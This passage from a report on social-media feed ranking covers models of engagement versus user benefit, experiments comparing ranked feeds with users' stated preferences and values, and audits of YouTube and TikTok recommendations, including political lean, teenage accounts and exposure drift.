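benefit = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p).

Suppose that v is 3 and c is 1:

| Content | q (span) | p (moreishness) | Items seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| Longer span | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 39 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.917 | 21 | 9 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |

Either a longer span or more moreish content can extend a session from 11 items to 21. The longer span roughly doubles the user's benefit, while the extra moreishness cuts it by more than half. An owner who looks only at session length would see both changes as equally successful.

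A real change to a feed usually alters span and moreishness together. If the value of each worthwhile item stays the same, a change that increases engagement reduces the benefit when

extra worthless items > (v − c)/c × extra worthwhile items.

With these numbers, the user is worse off if the change adds more than two worthless items for each extra worthwhile one. The value of items can also fall without changing engagement. If v drops from 3 to 2 in the original case, she still sees 11 items, but her benefit falls from 19 to 9.

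The reflective side also decides whether to use the platform at all. If p rises to 0.96, the expected benefit is −4, so she quits. If the owner raised p in small steps, her sessions would grow from 11 items to 29, and then she would stop using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe engagement climbing steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

Whether pursuing engagement hurts users depends on the content the owner can choose from. On a site for guitar lessons, the videos that hold people longest may also be the ones they keep learning from, so engagement would be a good guide. On a site where the most gripping videos mostly just make people want to watch more, engagement would be a poor guide. Even a well-meaning owner needs evidence other than engagement to know which kind of site it runs, for instance from asking people about the videos afterwards or seeing who leaves.

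The model is theoretical, so it can't show how common such losses are. It also measures users' welfare by what they prefer on reflection, although people sometimes regret harmless fun, and it doesn't address whether the system changes what people want.

### Retention and surveys

Companies can reply that they don't maximize session length alone, since they also run surveys and track how many people still use the service months later. In the simplified model, an owner who tracked retention would avoid p = 0.96, because users leave there. But a user stays whether her benefit is 39 or 1, so retention shows only whether she gets more from the service than she would by leaving. If she stays mainly because her friends do, as the students in the TikTok and Instagram experiment seemed to, it shows even less.

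For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked for large platforms, brought together people from industry and universities for a day, drew up a list of claims, and looked for public evidence on each. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, meaning that people come back to the feed more, which supports the companies' reply. However, retention can rise further when the system also uses surveys about individual items and signs of quality, such as approval from people who usually disagree with each other. This weakens the argument that a company has to choose between growth and a better feed.

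The same review found that ranking changes can affect how often people report bad experiences such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. People rarely use the controls that platforms offer, but when they do, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Much of this evidence comes from the platforms, which can choose what to publish.

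When a company predicts survey answers, as Facebook does, the weight it gives the prediction determines how much this helps users. Suppose the user has a 60 percent chance of calling the friend's photo worth her time and a 20 percent chance of saying so about the insulting post. Adding this prediction to the 2023 formula would put the photo first only if the prediction's weight were above about 1.7. At a weight of 0.5, the insulting post would stay on top, though the company could truthfully claim to use surveys.

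Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users can now describe in their own words what they want to see. A language model interprets the request, and the system combines it with the interests it infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. A user can therefore ask for fewer political quarrels even if she keeps joining them. But people rarely use such controls, so how the feed treats someone who never types anything matters more.

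The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed stronger rules in *Better Feeds* (2025). Platforms would have to publish the data and weights their rankings use, along with the figures by which they judge product teams. Those figures would provide some of the information missing from published code. Platforms would also have to offer a ranking designed for users' long-term benefit and make it the default for minors. They would withhold new changes from some users for a year or more and publish audited comparisons, which could reveal a slow decline.

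Publishing the weights also makes it easier to game the ranking, a risk the Knight First Amendment Institute raised when Twitter first released its code. Mick's thread about X's weights is mostly advice on how to get more reach.

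## Comparing what is shown with what users say they want

If a feed's ranking gives heavy weight to replies, an investigator has reason to suspect that it favours quarrels, but this doesn't show that users mind, since some people enjoy them. The direct way to find out is to ask users about the posts the ranking picked for them and the posts they would otherwise have seen.

### How the comparison works

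The investigator captures two lists for the same user at the same moment: the top of her ranked feed and the top of a baseline feed, usually the newest posts from accounts she follows. The user then sees the posts from both lists in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and answers the same questions about every post. The effect of the ranking is the average answer for the ranked posts minus the average for the baseline posts. Because each user rates both lists, it matters little that some users are harsher judges than others.

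Milli, Carroll and colleagues used this method with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their personalized feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest posts from the accounts each participant followed. They left out ads and duplicates between the two lists, so most people judged about twenty posts.

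For each post, participants rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. If they considered the post political, they also rated its leaning, whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and how it changed their view of each side. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking of their 26 outcomes afterwards.

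### What Twitter's ranking selected

| Readers' judgment | Ranked feed compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 SD |
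| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Judged by what users say they want, and compared with a newest-first feed, Twitter's feed as a whole didn't work against its users. They wanted its posts very slightly more, presumably because the ranking chose well outside politics. But they wanted its political posts less than those in the newest-first feed. If answers on the three-point scale have a standard deviation of about 0.8, that loss is as large as if 14 in every 100 political posts had dropped one step, such as from "indifferent" to "no". Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalized feed, so measuring time spent would not have revealed the problem.

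The findings about anger and hostility don't depend only on participants' judgment. Milli and her co-authors asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the posts and got similar results. No such check exists for what participants said they wanted. Some may have enjoyed the political fights and been reluctant to admit it.

The participants were also younger than Twitter's users in general and more often Democrats. Because the study captured their feeds at single moments, it can't show whether their lower opinion of the other side lasted. Its data predate the published code, several changes to the weights and the prediction model that X now uses, so they describe Twitter in early 2023, not the current feed.

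### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues used the same data to simulate a different feed. They sorted each person's twenty or so posts by whether she had said she wanted to see posts like them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. These posts were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter chose.

Most of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans, and fewer posts from Republicans overall. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ measurably from their views under Twitter's ranking. Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people a more pleasant feed with a larger share of posts they agree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed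 had much less hostility without an increase in that share.

The simulated feed necessarily beats Twitter's on stated preference because it is built from the same answers used to measure that preference. A live system would have to predict those answers, but it would also have far more than twenty posts to choose from, perhaps including polite ones from the other side that readers would welcome. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gives another reason not to assume that people want only agreement. Its participants thought about their feeds as a whole and considered the balance of perspectives, which is a property of a feed rather than of a single post. Someone could answer "no" to each post from the other side and still object to a feed with none.

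Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a system that predicts what users say they want. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. Models trained on those ratings then used 6,488 new participants' reactions to 42 articles to predict which of ten others each person would most want to read and which they would ideally want to read. Each participant was given one of those two articles or, in the control group, a random one. Everyone then read the article, whether or not they had chosen to.

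The two models disagreed for 2,504 people:

| Outcome | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who got the "ideal" article were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. But the model of ideal preferences tended to pick articles such as personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and people may report that finance tips left them better off because they think they should. They also enjoyed those articles less, so which system worked against its readers depends on whether we measure enjoyment or feeling better off. A single article also can't show how readers would feel after a month of using either system.

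### Comparing the feed with users' values

Asking users about every post limits a study to the few posts they have the patience to judge. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead asked 715 American X users about their values in general and then examined which values the feed promoted. They collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

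A language model trained on human ratings labelled how strongly each post expressed each value. People often disagree about this: one reader may see a post about a new police station as concern for safety, and another may see it as a display of power. *Whose Values?* (2025), an earlier paper led by Epstein, treats this disagreement as real and predicts how a particular person would read a post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a related project, checked another model's labels on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model missed the average human rating by 0.95 points, and a single person missed the average of the others by 1.07. Such labels are about as good as one person's judgment, but they can still be badly wrong about a single post, so only averages over many posts deserve much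 trust.

Epstein and his co-authors then measured amplification, the extra exposure an item gets from the ranking compared with a baseline. Their baseline was the posts from accounts each person followed, and they estimated how much the values expressed in a post changed its chance of reaching the For You feed. The ranking amplified posts about tradition, public safety and obeying rules, and reduced the exposure of posts about caring for others, dependability and protecting nature.

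To compare this with what people valued, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n values and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank)/(n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, tolerance, tradition, wealth, while the feed ranks them tolerance, tradition, wealth, caring. Caring is three places off and each of the others is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

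In the real data, users' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values that the ranking amplified. The 95 percent interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.169 to −0.132, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though the misalignment is small. This correlation describes only what the ranking adds, so a user's feed may still mostly suit her values because she chose accounts that do. The amplification figures also come from an analysis across users, so they describe the feed's general tendency better than they describe any one person's feed.

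Unlike Milli's study, this one didn't ask people whether they wanted the posts. Someone who ranks caring as her most important value may open X mainly for football scores. A feed full of football would then look misaligned with her values, even though it wouldn't disappoint her.

A preregistered replication found a similar pattern but weakened the general claim. The correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). Democrats were the only group for which both studies found clear misalignment, so this is partly a question of whether some groups are harmed more than others.

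### The part replies may play

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the misalignment. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the type of response, but the correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People seem to like posts they agree with and argue with many of those they don't. Under the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so arguing with a post could have led the system to show a user more posts of the same kind.

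Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article on the study, goes further and describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict that. The evidence about replies is also thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 responses from 149 people, and only 6.8 percent of responses were replies. If that share refers to the same 961 responses, the finding depends on about 65 replies. Epstein and his co-authors acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested the explanation.

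It did get some support from inside the company. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger, but that the system no longer favours replies in this way. In July 2026, X gave replies to friends' posts what he called a "15x boost", and he claimed that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. The weights X published in August show an increase from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other, which adds 15 points but is only a fourfold increase. Bier offered no data for the drop in ragebait, and an outsider would have to repeat the study on the new feed to check it.

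### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) changed what people saw in their ordinary feeds, which neither Milli's study nor Epstein's did. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a random subset of 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

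People used the sites less when the toxic posts were hidden. An index of time spent, posts seen, reactions and ad clicks fell by 0.054 SD, and daily time on Facebook fell by about 9 percent. Some of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit. What people wrote also became less toxic. If use were evidence of benefit, the drop in use would suggest that hiding toxic posts made people worse off.

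Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) ran a second experiment, registered as *Toxicity and User Engagement*, with 4,120 participants to test that conclusion. Participants typed out the text of mock Facebook posts, some more toxic than others, and could click to see the comments. They then named the payment they would want for a future task of reading similar posts. If a participant would read friendly posts for $3 but wanted $3.50 for hostile ones, the hostile posts made her 50 cents worse off, however often she clicked on them.

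More toxic posts made people 18 percent more likely to open the comments. One of the researchers reported in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the effect on welfare was mixed, with some toxic posts lowering it. The extra clicks therefore aren't evidence that people benefited, but the experiment also doesn't show that they would be better off without every rude post. Participants were also paid to read the posts, which differs from scrolling through a feed by choice.

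The drop in use gives companies a reason to keep toxic posts. They might avoid some of that drop by ranking the posts lower instead of hiding them. Milli and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment in which lowering the rank of posts hostile to the other political side did not reduce liking and sharing.

### Can users correct the feed?

Users who get recommendations they don't want can try to correct the feed with the buttons it provides. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a test that was under way in December 2021, measured how well this worked on YouTube, using data from 22,722 volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "dislike" 12 percent, and "not interested" 11 percent. Mozilla also found that bad recommendations came back over time.

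In an accompanying survey, 39.3 percent of participants reported no change after using YouTube's controls, 23 percent reported mixed results, and 27.6 percent reported that the unwanted videos stopped, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*. YouTube may have improved the controls since.

Users can also train the system by ignoring what they don't want, but this takes patience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to calculate how much. In the model, a user deliberately chooses whether to start an item, but how long she stays depends on impulse. The system learns from what she starts and selects items to maximize the time she spends.

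Suppose she wants music to work to. A calm track is worth 10 to her. A song by her favourite singer is worth only 8, because it distracts her, but it keeps her listening longer. The service therefore prefers to play the singer. If she refuses the singer once, she gets nothing for that turn but calm tracks from then on. If each turn counts γ times as much to her as the one before it, refusing is worthwhile when

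10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ), or γ > 0.8.

Shirali converts this into a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of turns she takes into account. With r_calm and r_singer as the two values, she will refuse only if

horizon > r_calm/(r_calm − r_singer) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5.

If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the user would need a horizon of more than 20 turns to gain by refusing them, although she would also lose less by accepting them. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the service never learns that she wanted something else. These thresholds apply when so many other listeners want the singer that occasional refusals wouldn't change what the service plays.

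A button can lower the threshold even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose a press costs her 1, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as a calm track does. The required horizon then falls from 5 turns to

(10 − (8 × ½ − 1))/(10 − 8) = 3.5.

Pressing the button shows the service what she wants, because listeners who came for the singer have no reason to press it. She no longer has to refuse every song to show this. But Shirali assumes that the system makes full use of the press. If a button works as poorly as "not interested" did on YouTube, the user goes to the trouble of pressing it and gets little in return. Shirali also assumes that the user knows what each item is worth to her, which is doubtful for someone choosing a video from its headline.

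### Ranking by declared values

Users could avoid training the system by setting the ranking themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a tool that re-ranks a person's X feed by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings, as in X's own formula. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A friend's request for blood donors, rated 5 on caring, scores 5. A colleague's boast about a promotion, rated 6 on achievement and 2 on power, scores 1. A politician's threat, rated 5 on power, scores −5 and goes to the bottom.

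In the first experiment, 141 people each saw four pairs of feeds made from their own posts. One feed in each pair used X's order, and the other put first the posts that expressed one of the person's most important values. Participants identified the feed ranked by their value in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognized the feed every time when the value was concern for nature, but did no better than guessing when it was avoiding upsetting others.

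In a second experiment, 250 participants set the weights with sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report on the project's website that recognition was 72.6 percent with one active value and 61.5 percent with several. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order.

A user may be able to recognize which feed reflects a value such as tradition without wanting to read that feed every day. The tool also re-ranks only posts that X's system had already selected, so it can't recover anything dropped earlier.

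Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that match the values they already hold. He suspects that many people want variety, though he has no data on it. Users can't ask for variety directly with the sliders. The closest of the 19 values is tolerance, but giving it a high weight brings up posts that express tolerance, which may all come from people who agree with the user.

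## Separating the effect of the ranking from the user's own choices

Suppose 18 of the 20 political posts in a user's feed favour the same party. She may have chosen most of them herself, so this doesn't show that the ranking is one-sided. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a feed can become one-sided without any algorithm. People pick content that suits their beliefs, and they mostly follow others like themselves. Personalized recommendations may then reinforce both tendencies, an effect known as a filter bubble. In the example above, if 17 of every 20 political posts from the accounts she follows favour that party, the ranking has added only one.

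Comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first list of posts from the accounts a user follows would show what the ranking contributes. This baseline is less useful on YouTube and TikTok, where many recommendations come from accounts the user doesn't follow and a list of everyone's newest videos would be useless, so researchers need another method there.

### Audit accounts, donated data and paired accounts

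An audit account, often called a sock puppet, is an account run by a program. The program watches or searches for chosen videos to give the account an apparent interest, then records what the system recommends. If two groups of accounts differ only in what they watched, differences in their recommendations show how the system responds to that behaviour. Each group needs several accounts, because the same behaviour doesn't produce exactly the same feed twice. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once, so that one test couldn't affect the next, and ran the accounts on computers in the country. The main weakness of the method is that researchers have to invent the behaviour, which may not match how any real person behaves.

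Donated data come from real people who give researchers a copy of their viewing history or install software that records what they see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) calls audits with human participants crowdsourced audits. These audits capture habits that no programmer would think of, but they mix the user's choices with the system's. A viewing history, for example, usually leaves out the recommendations the user ignored. Researchers also have to recruit volunteers and protect their privacy, and the people of most interest may not volunteer. The heaviest viewers of extreme videos are rare and unlikely to sign up for a study, according to Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

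Their own method, paired accounts, combines real histories with automation. Several accounts first watch the same videos that a real person watched, so the system has the same information about each. One account then continues with what the person actually watched next, while the others follow only recommendations. The difference between them is

effect of relying on recommendations = partisanship of the recommended path − partisanship of the person's own path.

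A negative result means the recommendations led to milder videos than the ones the person chose. The method requires detailed viewing records from a large panel and a lot of computer time. The accounts that follow recommendations must also use a simple rule, such as always playing the top one.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

Early audits of YouTube used accounts with no viewing history. Haroon and colleagues summarize two of these audits, in which about 5 and 16 percent of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. They argue that these figures probably understate the problem, because YouTube had no history to use for personalizing recommendations. They therefore trained 100,000 audit accounts. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political positions ranging from left to right. A program then recorded the account's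 homepage and, starting from a fixed video, played whatever YouTube recommended next.

To place a video politically, the researchers looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known conservatives (C) and liberals (L) those people followed, and calculated

slant = (C − L)/(C + L).

Haroon and colleagues scored videos from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on whom their sharers followed, so a video whose sharers followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals would score 0.5. They found that YouTube responded to a one-sided history by recommending videos that matched the account's politics and became increasingly extreme, especially for right-leaning accounts. But real right-leaning viewers might watch the same videos, or more extreme ones, without the recommendations.

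Hosseinmardi and colleagues used matched accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own choices. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation beside the current video, one followed a random recommendation beside it, and one followed a random recommendation from the homepage.

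On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the real person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the person's partisanship. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's choices. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the recommendations beside the video after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

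Subscription data also suggest that what users already want matters more than recommendations. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with survey answers from 1,181 Americans and found that a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most viewing of extremist channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites, while people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them. However, a recommendation may have led some of the subscribers to subscribe in the first place. Hosseinmardi's team also subscribed the accounts that copied the 17 heaviest far-right viewers to those viewers' three most visited channels, and got very similar results.

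These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Haroon's team compared recommendations with a politically neutral mix, while Hosseinmardi's team compared them with what the person went on to watch. A far-right viewer's recommendations can be more extreme than the average video and still be milder than the videos she chooses herself.

The comparison with a viewer's own choices comes closer to testing whether the ranking works against her, but it doesn't show what she would have watched on YouTube without recommendations, because the real viewers saw recommendations too and could pick the most extreme one on the page. If one in fifteen homepage videos is extreme, an account that chooses at random will rarely play it, but a viewer drawn to such videos can choose it every time.

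Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and studied only desktop users. Their results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its system to recommend fewer borderline videos, so they can't show whether earlier versions had already changed what these viewers watched.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a Twitter audit that also points to users' choices. Audit accounts that ignored Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow built more uniform networks than accounts that used them.

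### TikTok's political recommendations in 2024

For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 new accounts each week from 30 April to early November 2024 and used software to make them appear to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Nine accounts first watched up to 400 videos favourable to the Democrats, nine did the same for the Republicans, and three went straight to the For You feed. For the next six days, the accounts watched whatever the feed offered, ten videos at a time, with hour-long breaks to avoid TikTok's bot detection. Some accounts failed or were shut down, leaving 323 usable runs out of 567.

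Republican accounts received about 11.8 percent more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more recommendations from the other side. Attacks on the opposing party accounted for most of the difference, and the numbers of likes, views, comments and followers didn't explain it. The researchers calculated that some unmeasured kind of appeal could explain it only if the gap between the parties' videos were 98 times as large as the gap in likes. If the gap in likes is tiny, though, a gap 98 times as large could still be small.

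The accounts also watched everything TikTok showed them, whereas a real Democrat would probably swipe past many attacks on her party and so be shown fewer of them. The researchers used transcripts to classify the videos, and only 23 percent of the videos had one, although they found no sign that the rest had a different political mix. The audit is good evidence that TikTok's feed responded differently to the two kinds of account. It can't show whether TikTok intended this, or whether either group of users would have preferred another mix.

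A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite lean. Its four accounts watched and liked left- and right-leaning political videos equally in January 2026. Left-leaning videos made up about 85 percent of the partisan videos they received at the start and about 90 percent by the end. The researchers suspect that current events may explain part of this. Four accounts is also a very small sample, so the two audits don't establish that TikTok reversed its treatment of the parties.

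### What new teenage accounts see

The latest of several audits of teenagers' feeds is *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026). It used three accounts for each stated age (13, 16, 19 and 40) in each of three countries (France, Italy and Sweden). The accounts only scrolled, for five days per country between 30 December 2025 and 11 January 2026. A language model then classified a sample of the videos using 13 categories of harm based on TikTok's rules.

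| Stated age | Harmful videos, France | Harmful videos, Italy | Harmful videos, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

In Italy and Sweden, the 13-year-olds' accounts got fewer harmful videos than the 19-year-olds' did. In France, the rate of harmful videos was about 23 percent at every age, including 40. Results from other audits conflict on whether young accounts get any protection. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reported minimal differences between youth and adult accounts in preliminary results, while Saffari and Pierri cite an audit in which 13-year-olds' accounts got harmful videos more often than 18-year-olds' did.

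"Harmful" covers a wide range here, from self-harm to gambling, and the largest category was sexually suggestive content. The labels are also rough. The model's verdicts agreed with those of native speakers at a kappa of 0.42, where

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 52 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.42 means the model and the people agreed on about 72 percent of videos. Labelling by machine cost only about $50, but the labels are too uncertain for differences of a few percentage points between ages or countries to mean much.

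In April 2026, the accounts also searched for terms related to harm. Between 35 and 56 percent of the search results were harmful, but afterwards the share of harmful content in the feed returned to about its earlier level. A few searches therefore didn't noticeably change what TikTok recommended.

The audit may understate what a vulnerable teenager sees. Its accounts moved to the next video within a second, so they never showed an interest in anything, while a girl who lingers on dieting videos gives the system a signal to show her more. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which accounts that expressed an interest in mental health received nearly 50 percent potentially harmful videos within five to six hours. That figure may be closer to what a teenager with that interest sees, but it would overstate what most teenagers see, because few watch one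 subject so consistently.

Results from new accounts can be misleading in other ways. A platform may show these accounts a wider range of videos while it works out what they like, or treat them differently because it suspects they are bots. They also have no friends and no years of viewing history. The count may also miss some of the worst videos, because the language model's safety filters blocked it from rating 1.1 percent of the videos.

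None of these audits of teenage accounts compares TikTok's ranking with a different ordering of the same videos. They can show that a child's account receives harmful material, or that a stated age makes little difference, but not how much the ranking adds to the account's exposure to that material.

### How a small preference can take over a feed

A system that learns from clicks on its own recommendations can turn a user's slight preference into a lopsided feed. This gradual change in what the user sees is called exposure drift.

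Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of football and music videos. The user clicks on a football video 10 percent more often than on a music video, and the system gives each topic a share of the next feed equal to its share of her clicks. If s is football's current share, then

next share = 1.1s/(1.1s + (1 − s)).

Each round multiplies the ratio of football to music by 1.1, so after n rounds

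football's share = 1.1ⁿ/(1.1ⁿ + 1).

| Rounds | Football's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 87% |

Her taste never changes. Given equal numbers of each, she would still click on football only about 52 percent of the time. But after ten rounds, about 74 percent of her clicks go to football because the ranking shows her so much more of it. An investigator who had only her donated click history would mistake her for a keen football fan.

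Systems can limit drift by exploring, which means showing some items outside a user's known interests. If the system in this example always split a fifth of the feed evenly between the two topics, football's share would level off at about 59 percent.

To measure drift on a real platform, an investigator needs a control account, because football may fill everyone's feed during a World Cup. Both accounts start with the same history. The test account clicks football slightly more often, while the control account clicks both topics equally often. Then

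drift = change in the test account's share − change in the control account's share.

If football rises from 50 to 72 percent on the test account and from 50 to 57 percent on the control account, the system's response to the extra clicks explains 15 of the 22 points. Several pairs of accounts are needed to separate this effect from chance. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a way to clone accounts in TikTok's mobile app from the same initial run, which helps ensure that both accounts start alike.

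Drift can also lead away from contentious material. In September 2025, Pecher and colleagues gave 32 TikTok accounts an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or American politics. For the next 15 days, each account watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking videos and any videos that matched its topic and opinion, and skipped everything else.

Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of every account except those interested in politics. Each topic had eight accounts. Those interested in politics received 5,117 videos about it in total, while those interested in the flat earth received only 735 on their topic, those interested in vaccination 126 and those interested in climate change 6. The popularity of cooking videos may explain part of this, but hashtags about vaccination were roughly as popular as those about politics, so Pecher and his co-authors doubt that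 popularity explains all of it. TikTok may deliberately hold back topics that attract misinformation.

On these accounts, up to about 80 percent of the feed matched their interests, compared with the 30 to 50 percent that *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites as typical for TikTok. Accounts that like and bookmark every relevant video give the system a much clearer signal than most people do, so their results probably overstate how quickly an ordinary feed would narrow.

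### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A well-meant change to the ranking can also set off drift. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

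The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

The researchers' explanation is that the system had shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them, and that it adjusted their later recommendations when they responded to the campaign's reminders. Consistent with this, their feeds shifted toward games, anime and sport, which tend to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos, and away from news and books. The campaign didn't change how live streams were ranked, and use of them stayed the same.

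Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Games gained only about 0.15 percentage points of the feed, and celebrity entertainment gained 0.03. For recommendations to explain a 15 percent rise in late-night use, the system must also have chosen better videos within each topic. The researchers infer that it did, because people watched a larger share of what it recommended. But people might have done so because the celebrities made them like the app more.

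The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The boost caused only about 16 in every 100 assigned users to receive a reminder, so if the whole increase came from them, their late-night use nearly doubled after a single short video.

The experiment didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so some users may have been glad of the extra viewing. But the campaign aimed to reduce late-night use, and by that measure the changed ranking left users worse off than the unchanged one. Counting only how many people received a reminder would have made the campaign look like a success.

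### Access to the platforms' own records

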